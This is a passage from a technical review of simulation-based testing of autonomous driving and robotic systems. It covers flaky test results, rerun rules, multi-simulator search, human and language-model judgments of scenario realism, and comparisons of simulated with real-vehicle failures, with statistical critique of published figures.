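A tiny difference matters most when the system is close to a decision. In one test that Osikowicz and colleagues repeated, the ego vehicle met a red car at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it crossed safely, hit the red car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then pushed through, hitting a motorcyclist as well.

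### How often the verdict changes

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often a test changes between pass and fail. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for a slower fifth one, and ran every test ten times. They fixed the random seeds wherever the simulators allowed it and made each simulator wait for the test program at every step. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

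| Set-up | Keeping to the lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, empty one-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

Amini and colleagues conclude that BeamNG is more prone to flaky results than CARLA. But the two simulators use different built-in autopilots, which could also explain the difference. The last two rows are easier to interpret because they share a simulator and an autopilot. With other cars, junctions and objects on the map, 67% of lane-keeping verdicts changed, compared with 1% on an empty road.

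Amini and colleagues also watched videos of 40 tests with varying results. Only one showed something physically impossible, when the streets disappeared and left the car in mid-air. In 11 others a vehicle behaved erratically, for example by spinning on the spot, and the remaining 28 showed ordinary driving with different outcomes. They therefore advise against discarding flaky tests in general. This advice is sound, although a video that looks normal does not rule out a simulator artefact.

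Osikowicz and colleagues used a newer version of Transfuser in CARLA. They cut a public benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes, ran each one ten times, and counted eight kinds of violation. The counts changed between runs in 40 scenarios, or 31%. A test with one collision in the first run and two in the second counts as flaky here even though it failed both times, so this figure is not comparable with the percentages in the table. Collisions with other vehicles varied the most.

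The same researchers found no variation in 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, where even the vehicles' paths were identical. Flakiness is therefore avoidable, at least in a simulator without pedestrians or cyclists and with a small neural network controlling the vehicle.

Rerunning has limits because an impossible event can recur in every run. In the least stable CARLA scenario, a software bug caused the ego vehicle to drive straight through a street barrier every time, although the number of collisions CARLA recorded ranged from zero to five.

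### How many failures out of five

Suppose a driving system has a real fault that makes it fail a certain test 30% of the time. After seeing it fail once, a tester runs the test five more times. The chance of at least one further failure is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

The chance of a majority, meaning three, four or five failures, is:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16%

A tester who keeps any failure that recurs will probably keep this fault, while one who keeps only failures that recur in most reruns will probably discard it. The stricter majority rule is meant to discard more spurious failures, however. If a simulator glitch makes a flawless system fail 2% of all runs, about 200 of 10,000 tests will fail the first time. The table shows how likely each rule is to keep a genuine or a spurious failure after five reruns.

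| Rule | Fault that appears in 30% of runs | Glitch that appears in 2% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 83% | 10% |
| A majority of failures | 16% | under 0.01% |
| Five failures | 0.2% | practically 0% |

The lenient rule would leave about 19 of the 200 spurious failures. More runs make it easier to keep genuine faults while discarding spurious failures. If the tester reruns each failure 20 times and keeps those that fail at least three times, the probability of keeping the fault is 96% and that of keeping the glitch is 0.7%. However, one run of Pylot takes 5.6 minutes, so 20 runs take almost two hours.

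These rules separate frequent failures from rare ones, which is useful only if the glitches are rarer than the faults. They treat a glitch that occurs in 30% of runs the same as a genuine fault.

Failure rates near 30% occur in practice. Amini and colleagues tested lane keeping with BeamNG's autopilot on the busier map. They found 240 failing tests when they ran 1,000 tests once, and 669 when they ran each test ten times and counted it as failing if any run failed. If the two sets of tests were alike, the 669 tests failed in about 36% of their runs on average.

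They present the larger number as an advantage of rerunning, but rerunning used ten times as many simulations. At the same rate, 10,000 single runs of new tests would have produced about 2,400 failures. Some of their other counts are also hard to reconcile. For CARLA's built-in autopilot, failures to keep a distance from vehicles rose from 0 to 645, although only 66 tests changed verdict over ten runs.

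Osikowicz and colleagues recommend measuring flakiness before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each. At five minutes a run, this takes 25 hours.

### Predicting which tests need more runs

Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. Each classifier receives the test's inputs, such as the weather and the vehicles' positions, and the fitness values from that run. It predicts whether any fitness value would vary over ten runs by more than 5% of the largest variation seen in that set-up.

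A test may count as flaky even if its verdict stays the same, so predicting flakiness differs from predicting a change of verdict. For example, the ego vehicle may pass a cyclist at 3 metres in one run and at 6 metres in the next, and succeed in the test both times.

For Pylot, the best classifier found 76% of the flaky tests, and 92% of its warnings were correct. For BeamNG, it found 93% and gave almost no false warnings. The BeamNG result is less impressive than it looks, because at least two thirds of those tests were flaky. Labelling every test flaky would have found all the flaky ones and been correct at least two thirds of the time.

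A simple check is to run the test a second time and call it flaky if the two fitness values differ by more than the limit. For CARLA's autopilot, this check found only 37% of the flaky tests. A classifier that also used the test's inputs found 75%, and 97% of its warnings were correct.

The researchers then used the classifiers to decide when to stop rerunning each test. Running 1,000 tests ten times each would have taken 10,000 simulations. With the classifiers, they needed 4,420 for CARLA's autopilot, 3,631 for Pylot and 4,396 for BeamNG. The fitness values were worse (further from failure) than those from all ten runs, but better than those from one run.

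These savings don't include the computing time needed for training. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each combination of simulator and driving system, using 1,000 tests with ten runs each. For Pylot, that takes about 39 days on one machine, so a classifier saves time overall only in a long series of tests.

### Shrinking a test that fails only sometimes

*Delta debugging* is a way to find the cause of a failure by removing parts of a test and checking whether the failure remains. A test of an elevator system may simulate a whole day with thousands of passengers, only a few of whom are needed to reproduce the failure. The method stops when removing any single remaining part would make the failure disappear.

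Flaky runs cause errors in this method. If a shortened test still fails 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of passing. When the run passes, the method treats the removed part as necessary and puts it back.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, developed three versions of delta debugging that account for flaky test executions. The first runs every shortened test many times, groups the failures by type and compares them statistically with the original failure. The second saves time by using quick checks to decide what to cut and doing the full comparison only when necessary. If the comparison fails, it returns to an earlier saved version of the test. The third also looks for stable moments in the simulation from which a shorter test can start.

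They tried the methods on three systems with different sources of randomness:

- an elevator dispatcher that uses a randomised search to assign elevators, in a deterministic simulator;
- a wheeled robot whose simulator and message delays vary between runs;
- a robot arm whose neural network generates movements from random noise.

The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues explain that shortening a test also removes events that add randomness without contributing to the failure. The choice of counting rule would then matter less. If shortening raised a test's failure rate from 30% to 80%, the chance of it failing in a majority of five runs would rise from 16% to 94%.

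It is best to measure the new failure rate on fresh runs, because a method that keeps the versions that failed most often will keep some that did so only by chance. Even if the rate is high, the simulator may still be at fault. Shortening the barrier scenario would help engineers reproduce a CARLA bug quickly and reliably, which is useful but provides no information about the driving system.

### Replaying the decision instead of the drive

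Testers can avoid the timing problem by replaying only the part of the software they suspect. The driving software Apollo consists of modules that exchange messages. One module estimates the car's position, for example, and another predicts how other vehicles will move. The *planning module* computes a path from the latest messages. It always computes the same path from the same messages, but in a full simulation the messages arrive at slightly different moments in each run.

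Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, give an example in which the ego vehicle has to go round a stationary car and then reaches another car waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, it stopped well behind the waiting car. In the other four, it pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the car.

Their tool records the messages during a test and works out which ones the planner must have used for each path. It rules out messages sent after the path appeared and messages older than those used for the previous path, and it favours the most recent of the rest. It then runs the planning module alone on these messages and compares the new path with the original. Of 231,463 paths, it reproduced 224,888 exactly. Rerunning the full simulation reproduced about 1,100 on average.

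Eight test generators produced 6,158 scenarios and 658 collisions. Huai and colleagues reran the scenarios nine times. Each round reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 collisions occurred in every round. Requiring a collision to recur every time would have discarded the other 187. The replay reproduced the path that led to the collision in all 658 cases.

These paths may not be faulty, although Huai and colleagues call them that because the ego vehicle would collide if it drove them. Another car could cause the collision by swerving into the ego vehicle. The generators that Huai and colleagues used include *AV-Fuzzer*. When Lu and colleagues tested Apollo with it, it mostly reported violations that the ego vehicle had not caused. Replay shows that a decision is repeatable, and engineers can use it to check whether a repair changes the decision. It does not show whether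 a better decision was available, which is a question of avoidability.

### Searching in several simulators at once

Rerunning a test in the same simulator cannot expose an error that the simulator makes every time, but running it in a different one may. Sorokin and colleagues made this comparison part of the search with *MultiSim*, which runs every new test in two simulators. They tested three lane-keeping systems on generated roads in the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. A test failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane.

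*MultiSim* scores each road on four numbers: the car's largest deviation in each of two simulators, the difference between those deviations, and how much the road differs from earlier ones. Suppose the car strays 2.8 metres in the first simulator and 2.7 in the second on road A, and 3.0 and 0.4 metres on road B. A search that used only the first simulator would rank road B higher. *MultiSim* also uses the second deviation and the difference, and road A scores much better on both.

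An earlier method called *digital siblings* runs a separate search in each of two simulators, then runs each search's tests in the other simulator and keeps the failures that occur in both. Its weakness is that either search can spend hours refining roads that fail in only one simulator.

Sorokin and colleagues call a failure valid, or *simulator-agnostic*, if it recurs in other comparable simulators. They ran each of a sample of failures five times in every simulator that the search had not used, and counted it as valid only if every run failed. The average share of valid failures was 70% for *MultiSim*, 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator.

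These percentages exaggerate the benefit of the joint search. A failure from a single-simulator search had to repeat in two further simulators, while a failure from either of the other methods had to repeat in only one. If every failure had an independent 70% chance of repeating in each further simulator, 49% would repeat in two, which is almost exactly the result for the single-simulator search.

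The number of valid failures found in the same time is a fairer comparison, and on this measure the results were mixed. For DAVE-2, the oldest of the three lane-keeping systems, the best pair of simulators found about as many valid failures as Udacity alone. For TCP, which also receives a planned route, two of the three pairs found clearly more than any single simulator. *MultiSim* therefore mainly reduces the number of doubtful failures engineers have to examine, and only sometimes finds more valid ones.

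The choice of simulators mattered at least as much as the method. With BeamNG and Donkey, about 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 but only about 26% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for TCP.

### Skipping tests on which the simulators will disagree

Running every test in both simulators takes a lot of computation, so Sorokin and colleagues added a surrogate model that predicts when the simulators will disagree. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on roads from ten earlier searches, half of which were designed to find disagreements. If the forest predicts more than a 70% chance that the simulators will disagree on a new road, *MultiSim* skips it without running either simulator.

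With BeamNG and Donkey, the average number of valid failures for TCP doubled from 4.1 to 8.3. The averages for the other two systems rose slightly, from 23.0 to 25.3 and from 15.5 to 15.8. For DAVE-2, the share of valid failures fell from 98.5% to 92.9%.

The predicted disagreements lay mostly on the boundary between roads that pass and roads that fail. One would expect this even from two good simulators. If the car strays 2.3 metres in one and 2.1 in the other, its paths are nearly the same, but a limit between those values makes one test fail and the other pass. Skipping such roads saves time but removes the tests that would show where a fault begins. It would be better to compare how far the car strayed in each simulator before treating different results as a sign of simulator error.

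### Combining a cheap simulator with a costly one

*SimFusion* instead predicts whether two simulators will agree in order to choose which one to run. The simpler simulator gives the driving software the exact positions of other road users and simplifies the vehicle's physics. The detailed one models sensors and physics more fully, which takes more compute. *SimFusion* uses the simpler simulator if a classifier estimates a more than 80% chance that both would give the same verdict on a scenario, and otherwise uses the detailed one.

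To train the classifiers, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The verdicts agreed for 78.5% of scenarios with the driving software Autoware Mini and for 62.3% with the motion planner FrenetiX, mostly because the scenario passed in both. According to their figures, only 6.5% of the failures in the less demanding simulator recurred in the more computationally demanding one for Autoware Mini, and 9.3% for FrenetiX. (The paper's text and these figures conflict over which simulator more often produced a failure that the other did not.) Overall agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular failure will recur in the other simulator.

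In the same search time, *SimFusion* found 2.1 times as many failures as a search using only the more computationally demanding simulator, counting only failures which that simulator confirmed. It also used 31% fewer runs of that simulator. The researchers attribute the gain to the classifier, but their own control experiment suggests that most of it came from mixing the two simulators. *SimFusion* found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a search that chose the simulator at random. For FrenetiX, this implies about 36 failures per search with random choice, compared with 44 for *SimFusion* and 16 for the more demanding simulator alone.

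The simulator that needs less compute also missed failures. The researchers sampled scenarios that had passed in it and had never been run in the more compute-intensive simulator. When they ran these scenarios in the second simulator, 20% failed in the emergency-braking test and 16% failed for FrenetiX.

### When agreement misleads

Agreement between simulators is strong evidence of a genuine failure only if the simulators' errors are independent. Suppose a search in one simulator finds 100 failures, of which 50 are genuine and 50 are artefacts. A second simulator reproduces 80% of the genuine failures and 10% of the artefacts. If the tester keeps only the reproduced failures, 40 genuine ones and 5 artefacts remain, so 89% are genuine.

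If the two simulators instead share the error behind half of the artefacts, all 25 of those repeat, along with two or three of the others, and the genuine share falls to about 59%. The tester loses 10 genuine failures in both cases.

Simulators with a common origin are likely to share errors. Udacity and Donkey, for example, both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. Two robot simulators with the same physics engine could both register a contact between objects that never touched. Testers usually give even unrelated simulators the same scenario and oracle, so a test with an unfair scenario or a wrong requirement fails in all of them.

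A real fault may also appear in only one simulator. If a car brakes too late on a slippery bend, a simulator that does not model tyre slip will never show it. The 70-metre road that one lane-keeping system passed in Udacity but failed in Donkey and BeamNG is a less clear case. The failure is invalid if all simulators must agree, but valid if a majority is enough. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that Udacity's car could not steer as sharply as the other two, so the simulators were not all modelling the same vehicle.

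*MultiSim* rejects a failure that another simulator does not reproduce, whereas *SimFusion* accepts the high-fidelity simulator's result. In the *SimFusion* scenarios, at most about a quarter of the tests that failed in the high-fidelity simulator also failed in the low-fidelity one. Requiring agreement would have discarded at least about three quarters of the high-fidelity simulator's failures, many of which may depend on the sensors and physics that the low-fidelity simulator leaves out.

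When a failure appears in only one simulator, testers can look for the feature that causes the difference, for instance by giving both simulated cars the same steering limits or by switching off the camera noise. If removing an unrealistic setting makes the failure disappear, they have good reason to call it spurious. If the failure depends on something that real roads also have, such as tyre slip, it is worth testing on a physical vehicle, even if it appears in no other simulator.

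## What people and language models judge to be realistic

Rerunning a test, even in a second simulator, cannot show whether its scenario was fair or its expected answer correct, so someone has to look at the test. One experienced engineer was enough to review seven learned rules about network traffic, but a generator that alters images can produce thousands of tests. Researchers therefore pay members of the public to judge a sample, and use their answers to check programs that could judge the rest.

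### Valid pictures with the wrong label

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators for image classifiers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of a picture. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers from which a generative model produces a picture. DeepJanus converts a digit into an outline, moves the outline's control points and redraws the digit. Each generator made 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, all starting from a 5. All except DeepJanus also made 20 photographs, starting from a pizza. The classifier gave every generated image a different label from the starting one.

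The researchers recruited 220 assessors through a crowdsourcing platform. Two of them looked at each picture and either named what it showed or answered that it showed nothing of the right kind. Averaged over the generators, people found 96% of the handwritten digits valid and 81% of the house numbers. (The study's headline figure of 84% comes from automated validators.)

Many of the valid pictures had lost their original label, however. Only about 38% of the valid house numbers still showed a 5.

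| Generator | Valid house numbers | Valid ones that still showed a 5 | Both, as a share of all pictures judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 60% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |

Only the pictures in the last column prove that the classifier made a mistake. Sinvad came second for validity, but only 6 of its 74 pictures prove an error. On the others, the classifier may have given the same answer as the assessors.

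These percentages exclude every picture on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. The excluded pictures made up about a quarter to a third of the house numbers and half of Sinvad's photographs, so the results describe the clearer pictures.

The generators and classifiers in this study are now old, but later work found the same problem in newer generators. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) had 364 people judge pictures from three types of generative model. The newest type, the *diffusion model*, produces a picture by removing noise step by step. With the larger of two step sizes, it produced 73 misclassified pictures of pizza. Assessors found all 73 valid, and 63 still showed a pizza. The same method produced 95 misclassified pictures of house numbers. Both assessors accepted 22 of these as valid,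 and only 4 kept their digit.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) compares a new diffusion-based generator with two earlier ones. People judged that 79% of the new generator's pictures kept their label, compared with 46% and 29% for the others. There were only 20 usable respondents, who saw only pizzas and teddy bears from the generator that scored 46%. Still, about a fifth of the new generator's "failures" did not clearly show the object that the classifier was supposed to recognise.

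### Filters trained on ordinary pictures

The usual automated validator is an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. Developers train it on the same data as the classifier, so it learns to rebuild similar pictures well. The *reconstruction error* measures how much the rebuilt picture differs from the original, and the validator rejects any picture whose error exceeds a threshold.

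Riccio and Tonella tested two such validators, which differ mainly in how they set the threshold. *SelfOracle* fits a curve to the errors on the training data, and they set it to reject only one ordinary picture in 10,000. *DAIV* also needs pictures unrelated to the task, such as clothes when the task is to read digits, and puts the threshold where it best separates these from the ordinary pictures.

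The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but some of their mistakes were systematic. DeepJanus drew its house numbers in black and white, unlike the colour photographs in the training data, and both validators rejected all 46 house numbers that people could recognise. Handwritten digits in the training data have a pure black background, which DeepXplore often changed. *SelfOracle* rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people recognised and accepted all 18 that people called invalid. DeepXplore had turned some pictures almost completely white or black, and a plain picture is probably easy to rebuild.

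The validators accepted every photograph, including some that people saw as a meaningless patchwork. Their 87% accuracy on this task is therefore just the average share of photographs that were valid.

Reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an image is, and testers often want unfamiliar images. An overturned lorry across the road at dusk is realistic, but few training sets contain one. *SelfOracle* was designed to predict when a driving system would misbehave, using unfamiliar images as a warning sign. Using it as a filter therefore discards the images it was designed to flag as dangerous.

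*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used reconstruction error to sort driving conditions by difficulty instead of rejecting them. Night, forest and dust storms were among the least familiar conditions. None of the four driving systems failed in more than 25% of the track's sectors in familiar conditions, but one of them, Epoch, failed in up to 87.5% in the least familiar ones. A strict threshold on reconstruction error would have removed night driving and many of the failures from the tests.

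In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combine reconstruction error with 12 other measures of how an altered image differs from its original. A classifier sorts the images it is confident about, a person labels a few of the rest, and the classifier trains again on the enlarged set. Its average accuracy was 97%. Using all 13 measures accounted for 15 percentage points of its gain over the older method, which uses reconstruction error alone.

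Their images show power-grid equipment, some with artificial snow. One counts as invalid because the snow is so thick that even an expert could not see a defect. This is reasonable if the system is required to find defects. But real snowstorms also hide equipment, and a system that reports "no defect" in a white-out has a fault if it should have reported that its view was blocked.

### Comparing the road before and after

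Baresi and colleagues use a more specific check for their own tests. While a simulator moves the car, a generative model alters each camera image, for example to show a desert or a night scene. If the altered image shows a straight road curving left, a driving system that follows the image will leave the simulated road, producing a spurious failure.

Their validator uses a neural network to mark the road in the original and the repainted image. It scores how well the two road areas match, from 0 to 1, and discards any image that scores below 0.9. Changes to the background do not affect the score, so an unfamiliar landscape can pass.

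To test the validator, the researchers showed people 108 pairs of images and asked whether the road was the same in both images of each pair. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports a false-positive rate of 3%, or 3 of all 87 pairs. The usual definition counts only the 23 pairs with a different road, which gives a rate of 13%. The validator also rejected 16 of the 64 good pairs, or 25%. The most useful figure for a tester worried about spurious failures is the share of accepted images that had the wrong road, which was 3 of 51, or 6%. The 3% is lower than this partly because the researchers deliberately took half of the pairs from images that the validator had rejected.

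An image can pass this check and still look wrong. The repainting method that people rated least realistic also caused the most failures. In the least familiar conditions, it led the driving system DAVE-2 to leave the road or crash 74 times, compared with 10 times for a method that does not change the road's pixels. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the odd-looking images may have misled the system, and that they were also further from its training data. If their odd look did mislead the system, the count includes failures that would not happen with real camera images.

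### When drivers disagree

In *AUTOMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the test tool's verdict as well as the edited picture. The tool uses a language model to turn a traffic rule into a change to the scene and an expected reaction, such as "add a red light, and the car should slow down". It then makes that change in a real recording and reports a violation if a driving network's predicted speed does not fall enough.

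The researchers showed 118 pairs of original and edited clips to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the network's predicted motion was reasonable.

| | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Tool reported none | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers rejected about a third of the reported violations (14.8 out of 44.1). They also saw a violation in about a third of the tests that the tool had passed.

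Some of these disputes concern the requirement. In one test, the tool added snow and the network kept its speed, which the traffic rule forbids but the drivers considered safe. In another, the network slowed down for a red light, as the tool required, but the drivers expected it to stop.

The drivers also disagreed with one another. The researchers measured this with *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

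kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If drivers see a violation in half of all cases, two who answer at random will agree 50% of the time. If they actually agree 62.5% of the time, kappa is (0.625 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Liang and colleagues report the same value, although they used a weighted version of kappa for answers on a five-point scale. By convention, a value of 0.25 counts as only "fair" agreement.

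Suppose every test has a correct verdict and each driver independently gets it right 75% of the time. Two drivers would then agree in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases, which gives the same kappa. A flawless tool would match a single driver's answer only 75% of the time, so a quarter of its verdicts would look like errors. The tool matched the drivers' answers 66.2% of the time. (These seem to be individual answers and not majority votes, since 14.8% of 118 is not a whole number.) The drivers' mistakes could therefore account for much of the tool's apparent error.

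In this model, asking more people solves the problem, since a majority of 15 drivers would be right 98% of the time. In practice, it does not help if the drivers apply different standards, as some did with the snow, or share a mistaken belief. For example, most people who have never seen a pedestrian on a certain kind of road may judge such a scene unrealistic. One driver in the study objected to a scene like this, which the researchers defend as rare but possible.

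People agree much better when they compare two clips than when they rate one. In *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), 15 judges chose between driving videos from different generators. Their agreement was high, with kappa values from 0.86 to 0.97, possibly because the differences in quality were obvious. A comparison also shows only which video is more realistic, and the better one may still be too poor for testing.

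### Language models as judges

A language model could judge every test with little effort. In *Reality Bites*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave three models written descriptions of driving scenarios, with the positions, directions and speeds of two vehicles at half-second intervals. They took 64 scenarios from a collection generated under realistic constraints and made 512 variants by changing one type of value for the second vehicle by 1%. Each model judged every scenario ten times. GPT-3.5 classified the scenarios as realistic 79.5% of the time, Llama2-13B 65.7% and Mistral-7B 47.0%.

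The researchers also measured whether a model's verdict survived the small change:

robustness = average number of "realistic" verdicts + the smaller number − the difference between the two

If a model accepts the original scenario 8 times out of 10 and the variant 6 times, its score is 7 + 6 − 2 = 11 out of a maximum of 20. GPT-3.5 averaged 12.59.

In November 2025, Wu, Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism*. GPT-5 judged only 61.3% of the scenarios realistic, fewer than GPT-3.5 had. Llama 4 Maverick judged 79.7% realistic and Mistral Small 3.2 73.6%. GPT-5's robustness also varied widely between roads, from 7.16 to 16.87. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

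They are also weak evidence of which model is the best judge. Every scenario in both experiments was supposed to be realistic, so a program that always answers "realistic" would score 100%, with a robustness of 20. GPT-5 may have been a worse judge than the others or just a stricter one. To find out which, researchers would have to include scenarios known to be impossible.

Some of the variants are also questionable. The 1% change applies to map coordinates, so it moves a car at −273 metres by 2.7 metres, close to the width of a lane. Wu and colleagues replayed all the variants and considered them realistic, but a model that classed some of them as unrealistic would not obviously be wrong.

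Like people, models that judge video agree more about rankings than about absolute verdicts. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) presents a tool that edits driving scenes according to written instructions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all rated it above two older tools, but their estimates of how often its scenes contained a collision ranged from 0.16% to 1.98%. A tester who wanted to discard faulty scenes would get very different results depending on the judge.

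The criteria can also penalise useful tests. *DriveCtrl* (2026) uses a language model to score how far generated videos deviate from real driving data, which again penalises whatever is rare in that data. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on 26,000 human annotations of driving videos. One of the rating scales gives low marks for sudden collisions and high marks for smooth, lawful traffic. This scale is sensible for rating a generator of everyday scenes, but using it to filter safety tests would remove the dangerous situations first.

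Some impossible scenarios can be detected without a person or language model judging them. In a survey reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about 76% of responses described test scenarios written by language models as inaccurate. One such error is a car that accelerates instantly from 0 to 100 miles an hour. A program can catch this by calculating the car's acceleration, and it will give the same result every time.

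### Realistic, possible and survivable

People who call a test unrealistic may mean that the picture contains errors, that the event could never happen, or that it rarely happens. The drivers who judged the edited clips answered a single question about realism, but they objected to things as different as a blurry video, trees that the editing tool had removed, and a pedestrian in an unusual place. Testers have reason to fix the blur but not the pedestrian's unusual position, though its rarity matters for estimating how often the failure would occur in real use.

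None of these judgements shows whether the system could have passed the test. A pedestrian stepping out within a car's stopping distance is realistic, even if no driver could avoid the collision. A light aircraft that has made an emergency landing on a motorway looks far less plausible, but if it is in plain view half a kilometre ahead, any competent driving system should stop for it, and a crash into it is a genuine failure.

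Testers can avoid some of this confusion by asking people separate questions about whether the picture is intact, whether the event is physically possible and what a good driver would do. If people disagree on any of these, it is better to mark the test as undecided than to discard it, since ambiguous cases may include the rare situations the search was meant to find.

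## Repeating simulated failures on real vehicles and robots

People can judge whether a test scenario is possible, but they cannot tell by looking at it whether a real car would fail. Testers can find out by repeating the test with a physical vehicle. The system may fail in both simulation and reality, in only one of them, or in neither. Failures that occur only in simulation may be simulator artefacts, and testing in simulation alone would miss those that occur only in reality.

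### A hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of this kind in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and then tested the driving software Apollo at the site itself. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops in the road and then walks on. The simulations varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they stopped (one to three seconds).

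A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian in front of the car had to be within 40 centimetres of it for the run to count as unsafe, while a pedestrian beside the car could be a metre and a half away.

About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers plotted the results and picked seven tests for the track: two unsafe ones, three safe ones with unsafe neighbours, and two safe ones with only safe neighbours. They took both unsafe tests from the largest group of failures. In some other unsafe tests, the pedestrian set off late, which was harder to stage with the track equipment.

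On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road in front of a real car. The two tests that had failed in simulation were run eight times in total. Five of those runs were unsafe, and in one of the five the car hit the dummy. The five tests that had passed in simulation were run 15 times in total, and one run was unsafe.

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) wrongly states that 62.5% of the unsafe simulated scenarios turned into real collisions. The car came too close in five of eight runs (62.5%) and collided in one (12.5%). Even as the share of runs in which the car came too close, 62.5% is very imprecise. The usual 95% interval for five out of eight is about 24% to 91%, and it treats eight runs of two tests as if they were eight different tests.

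The same test often gave very different results. In four runs of one failing test, the smallest distance ranged from 2.1 to 6.2 metres. In five runs of a test that had passed in simulation, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. In another test that had passed, the simulated car had stayed 5.9 metres away, but the real one came within 1.9 metres on its first run and stayed more than 5.7 metres away on the next two.

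Some of this variation may come from the equipment, because an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues therefore took four recorded runs, measured what the dummy did, and simulated each run five more times using those measurements. At the worst point, the real and simulated cars were still 5 to 11 metres or seconds apart, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope precisely.

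The researchers replayed the car's records to look for the cause of each of the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. The car had already braked, but it then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood in the road. It could have avoided the collision by continuing to wait, so this failure is hard to dismiss as spurious. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk round the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first.

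The test that produced the collision had two unsafe runs, one caused by a detection failure and the other by indecisive planning. Therefore, when a test fails both in simulation and on the track, engineers still need the records of both runs to tell whether the same fault caused both failures.

The track runs confirmed both simulated failures, since each failing test had at least two unsafe runs. The three safe runs therefore do not make either test spurious. The success rate of the simulator's warnings is 62.5% when counted by run and two out of two when counted by test.

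### Noise in a robot's camera

A larger comparison followed in October 2026, in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* by Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta. It tested a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot. A neural network steers the robot round a track marked with coloured tape, using images from a front camera. The test generator adds up to ten small circles of random noise to the images, searching for sets of circles that change the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. A test fails if the robot leaves the track.

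The search produced 600 such sets, called perturbations. The researchers picked 60, half of which had caused failures in simulation, to test on the physical robot. They ran each one once on the real robot and twice in the simulator, whose results vary between runs, and compared each simulator run with the matching physical run, for a total of 120 comparisons.

| | Failed in both | Only in simulation | Only in reality | In neither |
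|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian dummy, 23 track runs | 5 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Wheeled robot, 120 comparisons | 58 | 3 | 28 | 31 |

If the simulator is treated as a predictor of real failures, its precision and recall for the robot are:

precision = 58 ÷ (58 + 3) = 95%

recall = 58 ÷ (58 + 28) = 67%

Only 5% of the simulated failures did not recur on the robot, so precision was high and few failures were spurious. Recall was lower because the simulator missed a third of the robot's real failures. For the car, the same formulas give a precision of 63% and a recall of 83%, although from far fewer runs.

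The 28 missed failures are simulator runs, although Sohail and colleagues describe them as 28 perturbations. Each perturbation had two runs, so the 28 come from between 14 and 28 different perturbations.

The precision is less impressive given how often the robot failed. Judging from the counts, 43 of the 60 perturbations (72%) made the real robot leave the track. Predicting failure every time, without any simulator, would have given a precision of 72% and a recall of 100%.

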